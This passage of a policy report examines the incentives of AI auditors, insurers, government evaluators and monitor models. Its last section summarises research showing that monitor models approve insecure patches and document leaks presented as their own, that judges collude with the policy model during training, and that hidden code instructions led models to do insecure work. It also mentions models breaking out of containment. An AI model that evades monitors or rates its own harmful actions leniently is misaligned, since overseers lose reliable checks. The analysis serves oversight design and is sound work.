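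The paper also sets demanding standards of competence for auditors, who need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. A firm that lacks some of these can bring in subcontractors or join a consortium. Auditors should have secure access to a model's internals, its training process, and the company's records and staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

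Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations with an interest in the outcome. These include Fathom, the insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Apollo Research, which charges for evaluations. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that took part in the debate over the FRONTIER Act. AVERI's US policy director praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but also asked for further improvements.

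Requiring developers to rotate verifiers gets less attention. The July bill's verification rules don't require a developer to change its IVO after a set period, and the cooling-off period applies only to people who change jobs. Gujarat's old audit system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years, but its auditors still filed false reports. With rotation, an IVO would also lose some of the knowledge that is supposed to be its main advantage.

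### How much the threat of losing a licence would help

The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to write down its doubts. The government must also revoke the licence if new technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete.

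But very few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so each contract would be a large part of a verifier's business. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally profitable clients and would certainly lose one by giving it a harsh report. A lenient report would keep the client, but with probability *q* the government would find out and the verifier would lose its licence and all *n* clients. Honesty is more profitable only if *q* is greater than 1/*n*, which is 10% for a verifier with ten clients and 50% for one with two.

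Leniency may also be hard to prove. Under the July bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that comparison, and years might pass before an accident showed who was right.

One useful provision of the bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a different verifier carried it out, the assessment would work much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat's experiment.

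If an approved model causes a catastrophe, victims can hardly ever sue the IVO. The July bill protects the IVO from all claims except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, because few organisations would take the job if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the bill, though, an IVO that approves a dangerous model risks its licence and reputation but almost none of its money.

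### What an insurer stands to lose

AI Frontiers' essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a developer harms if the developer is legally responsible. This puts the insurer's own capital at risk. A shareholder in the developer can gain enormously if a product succeeds, and can lose no more than the value of the shares. The insurer can gain no more than the premium but can lose as much as the policy limit, so it has much more reason than a shareholder to worry about a rare accident.

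A hypothetical small developer has $300 million to lose. Each year its product has a 2% chance of causing an accident for which it would owe victims $1 billion. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, an accident would bankrupt the developer after it had paid $300 million, so the safeguard would save it 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year on average. The developer therefore doesn't buy the safeguard, although it would reduce the expected damage by $10 million a year.

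Now suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover. The insurer charges its expected payout plus a quarter for expenses, capital and profit:

| | Chance of an accident | Expected payout | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 2% | $20 million | $25 million |
| With the safeguard | 1% | $10 million | $12.5 million |

The safeguard now saves the developer $12.5 million a year in premiums, so it is worth buying. The insurer also has a reason to check that it works, because its expected payout rises by $10 million a year if the developer claims the discount and switches the safeguard off. That makes a $1 million inspection worthwhile. The insurer has a loss *d* that justifies the effort of checking, which the salaried overseer in the toy model lacked.

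The developer still chooses its insurer and may look for a lenient one. But an insurer that underestimates the danger to win a customer has to pay the resulting claims, whereas a lenient verifier leaves the losses to others. The insurer's employees have less reason to be careful, because someone who earns a bonus on this year's sales may have left before the claims arrive.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples of insurers reducing harm. Car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout now works for AIUC, though he finished the research before joining. These examples are encouraging, but engineers, regulators and unions were also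 trying to improve safety, and there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

Sceptics warn of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will pay. Trout accepts the danger but finds that insurance can still reduce harm where people had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. The small developer above is an example, since without insurance it ignored $700 million of the damage it might cause.

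### Where insurance fails

An insurer also has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy limit. Suppose the accident would do $50 billion of damage, but the law still requires only $1 billion of cover. A better safeguard, costing $100 million a year, would halve the 2% risk, preventing $500 million of expected damage each year. It would save the developer only $12.5 million in premiums and $3 million of its own expected losses. Neither the developer nor the insurer would pay for it.

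The law could require more cover, but insurers may refuse to sell it. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, which concern much smaller harms than a catastrophe. After the 11 September 2001 attacks caused them $32.5 billion in losses, insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

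Anthropic could pay for a $1 billion accident out of its own cash, so it already has a financial reason to prevent one. Insurance would add most to the incentive to prevent accidents too large for even Anthropic to pay for, but insurers are least able to help with those.

A large developer might also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Trout says Google and Microsoft already do this. The parent bears the captive's losses, so a captive brings in no outside money and little independent judgement. A law that accepted captives would let the richest developers avoid being checked by an outside insurer.

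Insurers also have few past AI losses to base prices on. Trout thinks this objection is overrated, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which was never possible with a nuclear plant. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every 4 years and one every 200 years.

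Trout worries more about the speed of change, since last year's losses may be of little help in predicting losses from next year's models. Insurers can still set premiums by a company's size and how widely people use its products. Such premiums discourage risky expansion, but a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

The other gap is harm for which nobody is liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that victims generally have to prove that a developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. For a new technology, no such precaution may exist. If courts held the small developer liable for only one accident in four, its premium would fall from $25 million to $6.25 million. The developer would then stop buying the $4 million safeguard, because the safeguard would save it only about $3.1 million in premiums.

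Avoiding blame can even be cheaper for insurers than preventing harm. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company attacked, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. This made it harder for the company to learn from the attack. He proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not anyone can prove negligence. That would give insurers a stake in preventing more of the harm, but it wouldn't raise the limit on what they can pay.

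### Sharing the losses

Trout prefers to address the shortage of cover with a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would pay premiums according to its risk, and no single developer would control the board. American nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual. A blog post from the University of Oxford (2025) suggests that making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes would encourage them to form mutuals, as many large American law firms have done.

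A mutual insurer would give engineers at rival companies, who understand the technology, a financial reason to check one another's safety. But competitors might also use those checks to learn secrets or hold back a rival, and a disaster that hit the whole industry would exhaust the insurer's funds just when its members were least able to replace them.

Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise the money, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes them for AI. Investors provide money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. This could bring in capital that insurers lack, though scattered investors are less likely than an insurer to inspect a developer's safeguards.

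All these schemes depend on reliable information about what developers are doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of this information as the most basic problem, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. Trout is more optimistic, because cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously.

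Licensed verifiers could supply this information, and a law could let the insurer choose and pay them. Verifiers would then work for a company that loses money when a report is too lenient. But the insurer would still have little reason to pay for investigating a disaster far larger than the policy covers.

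## Government overseers of AI and their conflict-of-interest rules

A civil servant earns the same salary whatever she concludes about a model, unlike a verifier paid by the developer. Most governments also limit what she may own and where she may work next. The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a public body that examines frontier AI, and these bodies differ more in their powers than in their ethics rules.

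### Three public bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents from a developer, test a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises it.

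Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models with the developers' agreement and can't compel a developer to hand one over or delay a release.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes it as the federal government's voluntary testing ground. Lawfare reported in October that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell who sees the results or what conflict-of-interest rules apply.

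"Voluntary" may also be misleading, because the Commerce Department has other ways to pressure a developer. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. The Institute for Law & AI criticised this as an improvised use of powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

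British and American evaluators work under general civil-service rules, while the EU wrote special rules for its panel:

| | EU scientific panel | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Members may keep them but must declare holdings above €10,000, or with at least 5% of the votes, in any one company | Staff must declare shares whose value their work could affect, and the department can tell them to sell | Staff may not work on matters that affect their shares, unless the holding is small or they get a waiver |
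| Past jobs | Members must declare the last five years | The department judges each case | Staff generally avoid cases involving an employer they left within the past year |
| Later jobs | No restriction | Staff may need permission for up to two years | Staff may never represent a company in a specific case they handled, and senior staff face further limits |
| Declarations | Public | Mostly internal | Confidential for most staff, public for the most senior |

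The AI Office's staff must follow the EU's general rules for officials. They may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest, and for two years after leaving they must tell the Commission about any new job. The Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with their recent work.

### The EU's scientific panel

The Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026. Most are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) forbids them to work for or have a contract with any provider of AI systems during their terms. An earlier draft would have excluded anyone with any conflict of interest, but the final version required only independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The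 stricter rule might have excluded many of the people who know frontier models best.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) includes a form on which candidates must declare their jobs, advisory posts, research grants and expert testimony from the past five years, as well as their current shares and patents. They must also declare the interests of their spouses, children and parents. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. The Commission can reject the candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings and votes.

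These rules leave some gaps. A member could hold €9,000 of shares in each of ten AI companies without having to list any of them under financial interests, although a final question covers anything else that might undermine their independence. The ban on contracts is also written for individuals, and it seems that members must declare their organisation's contracts but aren't excluded because of them. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations.

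The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and can close it without acting. If the panel wants documents from a developer, 20 members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Only the two or three members assigned to the task may read what the developer sends.

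The panel's rules do more to prevent bias than to encourage effort. Members have little financial reason to look for hazards, since the Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A member who suspects a hazard would have to investigate it in her spare time and then persuade 30 colleagues.

The panel has been useful so far when the AI Office wanted its help. After a special meeting in October 2026 on models escaping human control, members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model broke out of containment and what they had changed since. It is less clear what the panel would do if the AI Office preferred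 to leave a developer alone.

The AI Office is small for the job. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those two teams in 2027.

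### David Sacks's waivers

The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He influenced policy and did not inspect models, but he worked under the same basic American law as CAISI's staff, which makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. The official who appointed them can waive the ban by finding that the investment is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect their work.

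David Sacks was a "special government employee", a part-time status limited to 130 days a year. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported that the post did not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but that he would have to stay out of matters affecting them. The White House then gave him waivers covering cryptocurrency and AI.

Ben Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. Sacks also sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

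The White House argued that the remaining investments were too small to influence him and that the country needed his knowledge. A spokeswoman said he had dealt with potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis.

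*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, found that Sacks's public filings left out the value of his remaining stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies and the dates on which he sold the others, so nobody could work out whether he had profited from his time in government.

Whether a holding is "substantial" depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an adviser is worth $1 billion and has 1% of that in AI start-ups. A policy that doubles their value earns him $10 million, which is only 1% of his wealth but more than most officials earn in a career. The person who wants to appoint him also decides whether this matters. An independent ethics office could be a better judge, but The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* notes that President Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month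 before the cryptocurrency waiver.

The argument about expertise is serious, because people who understand start-ups have often invested in them, but it supports asking them for advice more than letting them decide policy. The looser rules for advisers are also meant for people who work part-time. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked Sacks how many days he had served, to find out whether he had exceeded the limit.

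The EU has a similar dispute over Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens' supervisory board, whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. He suspended his seats on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026). But he remained chairman of Siemens, and the Commission responded to that conflict by saying he would attend fewer board meetings (Cuomo, 2026). Transparency International and three other groups objected, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026).

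### Stakes that don't appear on a form

An official who owns no shares can still gain or lose by her verdict, for example if it affects her agency's funding. FedScoop reports that CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress, and that the commerce secretary renamed it from the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2025. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for it through 2029. Until Congress passes something like it, the administration can shrink or redirect CAISI fairly easily, so its staff have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the White House. They might be too gentle with a company the president likes and too harsh with one he dislikes.

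Budgets can also push an agency towards alarm, since a frightening discovery is a good argument for more staff. Britain's institute, like METR, risks losing early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

The prospect of a later job at an AI developer may be an overseer's largest stake. Suppose an evaluator believes a favorable report would raise her chance of a job at the developer by five percentage points, and that the job would pay $1 million more over several years than staying in government. The favorable report is then worth $50,000 to her on average, and a declaration of her shares would not reveal this.

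The hope of a later industry job can influence an official even if no one offers her one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which an investigator or whistleblower can expose. An official who hopes for a job only needs to know how companies have treated lenient officials in the past. The usual measures against corruption therefore do little to prevent this kind of influence.

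### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The best evidence that they do comes from the U.S. patent office, whose examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent. Many soon leave for the law firms that file inventors' applications. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them, and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners couldn't pick out the strong applications from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners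 treated the same firm.

Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, an increase of about 13% to 18%. They were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't, which weakens innocent explanations, such as an examiner admiring a firm's work and therefore wanting to join it. In the strictest comparison, examiners favoured their eventual employer by 8.5 points and other firms in the same postal district by 5 points.

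Two other results support the same explanation. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the inventions were less important.

Tabakovic and Wollmann still don't recommend a ban on such moves. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job might make examiners work much harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann couldn't tell from their data whether these benefits outweigh the bias.

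Lawyers at the SEC, the American share-market regulator, seem to behave differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer was by the share of investors' losses recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, the lawyers who went on to firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues, though lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

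This evidence is weaker, because the tougher lawyers may have had stronger cases. The study also measured how tough lawyers were on average. As Tabakovic and Wollmann note, it did not test whether they went easier on the firms that later hired them.

The two results may also differ because the employers want different things. A firm that defends companies in court wants lawyers who win, and an SEC lawyer can show that she is one by beating such firms. A patent firm wants its applications approved, so an examiner does little to impress it by rejecting them. Credit-rating analysts fall in between. In studies that Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise, analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but one study found that such analysts were more accurate overall.

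AI evaluators probably face both incentives. Developers hire people who are good at breaking models, so an evaluator who finds a way around a safeguard improves her chances of being hired. But she may hurt those chances by concluding that a developer should not release its most profitable model. If so, she would have reason to look for faults that the developer can fix quickly and to avoid recommending a long delay.

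One compromise is to bar evaluators for a year or two from joining any developer they have assessed, while leaving other jobs open. This would solve only part of the problem, since the patent examiners also favoured firms that merely might have hired them. With so few frontier developers, an evaluator could get a job at one they hadn't assessed just by being known across the industry as reasonable. A ban covering every frontier developer would reduce bias more, but an agency would have to pay well to recruit anyone under it.

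### What inspectors know

Rules against favouritism can also stop officials from using what they know. In Gujarat, the state regulator's inspectors normally choose which factories to visit. They can use this freedom to catch the worst polluters, or to protect friends and threaten factories that don't pay bribes. A trial, separate from the audit experiment, tested the effect of choosing some of the visits at random.

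Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report the trial in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants followed the rules only slightly better than the others. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits that inspectors chose, and extreme polluters were the ones the regulator was most likely to punish.

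The researchers then built a model of how the regulator chose its targets. They estimated that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants inspectors expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the trial also found that random visits were less effective at catching the worst offenders.

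Local knowledge could plausibly matter that much. If 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make only 20 visits, random visits will find one of them on average. An inspector who knows the area, and whose 20 main suspects include three of the five, will find three.

An AI regulator has to choose what to test, because no team can test everything a frontier model might do. Someone who has trained such models will have a better idea of which safeguards tend to fail and which internal records to ask for. This is a good reason to hire from the industry and let experienced evaluators follow their suspicions. An agency could still assign perhaps one check in five at random, to see whether its evaluators are overlooking problems or going easy on particular companies.

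Government overseers need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed agency could then let dangerous models through even if its staff were unbiased. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, such as the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

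### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, so its details may change. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

An evaluator based at the company can learn things that a visitor can't. She can watch a model during training, including one the company uses only internally. She can ask engineers about a problem on the day they notice it, whereas METR arrived at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and had six days to reconstruct events. If the law gives her a right to be there, the company can't remove her for writing a harsh report. A legal right to records could also prevent a cancelled check and heavy redactions like those METR faced at Anthropic, but the law would have to grant that right explicitly,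 because being based at the company would not give her access to everything.

She may come to see things as the company does. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press them about problems. Beim relied largely on interviews, and the statistical studies of bank examiners that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite have tended not to find capture. Still, his report is a warning, because placing examiners inside banks is the arrangement most like the one in the draft.

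Staying independent could be harder inside an AI company than inside a bank. An evaluator would work beside people who earn many times her salary and who could recommend her for a job. She might also come to like them and share their belief that a rival would be more reckless. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fixed salary would not protect her from this.

Regular rotation would help, but very short postings would waste much of an evaluator's time. If she needs three months to learn a company's systems, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting but only a twelfth of a three-year posting.

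The agency could also separate gathering evidence from judging it. Evaluators inside the company would collect records and run tests, and a second team at the agency, with no friends at the company, would decide whether the risk was acceptable. This is close to Fama and Jensen's rule that the person who proposes a decision shouldn't approve it. The separation would also make a lenient evaluator easier to spot, provided she had to pass on the raw test results and not just her summary.

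## Monitor models separate from the model they watch

An AI agent can take more actions in a day than a team of inspectors could read, so developers also use monitor models to check what their policy models do. A monitor's verdicts can lean towards the policy model for any of three reasons:

- **Reward:** the monitor scored higher in training when the policy model succeeded.
- **Shared weights:** the monitor is a copy of the policy model, so both have the same weights, the internal numbers that training sets.
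- **Own text:** the work under review appears in the conversation as something the monitor wrote.

None of these requires the monitor to want anything, and each can occur without the others. For example, a copy of the policy model can read the work in a new conversation where nothing identifies the work as its own.

### When reward depends on the policy model's success

Suppose a monitor must approve or block work without any evidence of whether it will succeed. The monitor scores 1 point for approving work that succeeds, loses 1 point for approving work that fails, and scores 0 for blocking. If 80% of the work succeeds, approving everything earns an average of 0.6 points per item, so training favours approval. Training would favour blocking only if the penalty for approving failed work exceeded 4 points. If the policy model improved until 95% of its work succeeded, the penalty would have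 to exceed 19 points.

*PROVE* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents, reaches a similar result for its own game. When feedback depends on outcomes, agents can earn the most reward by accepting claims without evidence, so *PROVE* does not treat this collusion as a malfunction. It also finds that the right penalty depends on a probability that varies between tasks and shifts during training. It therefore favours rewarding agents for following the checking procedure, whatever the outcome.

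Some rewards tie a checker less closely to the other model's success. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic model earns reward only if it names a real weakness, the writing model follows its advice, and that part of the text improves. The critic earns no reward for praising bad work, but it also earns none for naming a serious fault that the writing model can't fix, which would be a drawback in a safety monitor.

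### Khullar and colleagues' experiments on own text

Coding agents often write a change to a program, called a patch, and then review it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. A conversation with a chat model alternates between the user's turns and the model's turns, and the researchers varied where the patch appeared:

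- in a new conversation, inside the user's turn;
- in the model's own earlier turn, after which the user asked for a rating;
- in the same turn as the rating, so that the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response.

They also varied who had actually produced the work. Self-generated items came from the model that rated them, while fixed items came from another model or a person, and the researchers could insert these into the rating model's earlier turn as if it had written them. In another test, they kept the work in the user's turn and changed only an explicit label attributing it to the rating model or to another model.

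The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one coding task, the models fixed real software problems and rated whether their patches were correct, and the researchers checked the patches by running the software's own tests. In another, hidden comments in the code contained instructions to do something insecure. The researchers kept the cases where the model followed them, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. Other tasks involved phishing messages and an email agent that could leak confidential documents. The researchers also used simpler tests with multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

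The correctness task measured how often a monitor rated a working patch above a failing one. A monitor rating its own patches in a new conversation still ranked 99% of these pairs correctly. The figure fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the monitor's own earlier turn, and to 89% when the monitor wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest on the patches a monitor most needs to catch.

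In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Equally large shifts toward rating a model's own action as riskier were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before answering did not reliably help.

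### Placement matters more than a label

The explicit labels made little difference. For a given model, average ratings under the different labels typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted substantially when the work appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it.

In the coding tasks, either condition alone had little effect. A model judged its own patches well in a new conversation, so shared weights were not enough to cause the leniency. Monitors also judged another model's patches well when these appeared in the monitors' own earlier turn, ranking 99% of pairs correctly. But in the phishing scenarios, which used only fixed items, placement alone shifted some ratings.

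*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of labels. Ten models rated sets of story ideas that they or other models had picked from a common list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had picked a set. Labelling a set "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had actually picked it. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

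The two papers disagree less than it seems. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Labels may well have a small effect in both settings, and placement may add a larger one when a model reviews its own work. The reason placement matters is unknown. Human auditors can favour a client without noticing, but similar behaviour in a model may have a different cause.

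### Why tests on fixed items can overrate a monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples because they can label the examples once and reuse them for every model. Such a test would miss most of the bias in the coding tasks. The monitor that ordered 99% of pairs correctly when judging another model's patches ordered only 89% to 92% correctly when judging its own patches.

A developer could then choose the wrong cut-off. Suppose faulty patches by other models score 3 or 4 for correctness in tests, so the developer blocks everything below 5. If the monitor rates its own faulty patches two points higher, they score 5 or 6 and get through. A realistic test has to use the policy model's own output and present it exactly as the monitor will see it in use.

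If a model isn't trained to report honestly with a separate reward, the simplest remedy is to move the work into a new conversation. This takes more computing, because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse the model's earlier calculations. The size of the problem in long, realistic tasks is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and saw few cases in which a model did something extremely harmful without a prompt designed to elicit it.

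### What became of self-preference

Research on shared weights began with the simpler question of whether models favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) called this self-preference and distinguished it from self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from others'. They used "self" to mean only that the same model wrote and judged the text, not that it had any notion of itself. Using summaries of news articles, they found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

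Later researchers asked how much of this self-preference was bias, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated cases where the judge's answer was better from those where it was worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, and models that did a task well also judged it well. Harmful self-preference remained, mostly on questions the judge itself had got wrong.

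Even that remainder may mostly reflect the judge's confusion. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer almost at random, and that answer is sometimes its own. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Across four earlier experiments, this comparison explained about 90% of the measured self-preference.

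On the news summaries from the 2024 paper, the effect even reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 choosing their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. Some bias remained on a general-knowledge test, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. After accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found no reliable self-preference when judges saw no labels.

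Training can still go wrong when one model fills both roles. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B as both policy model and judge on school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, although the policy model's true accuracy had not measurably changed. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. This doesn't prove that shared weights were the cause, since a policy model might also learn to write wrong answers that a separate judge accepts.

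### Is a different model enough?

A developer can remove all three sources of leniency by using another company's model as the monitor, never training it on the policy model's success, and showing it the work in a new conversation. This monitor has no stake in the result, but it may still miss the same faults because it has learned the same mistakes, which is a failure of competence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

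similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly will both be right 64% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8). Both will be wrong 4% of the time, and they will give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases (1.3%), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

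Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' true accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

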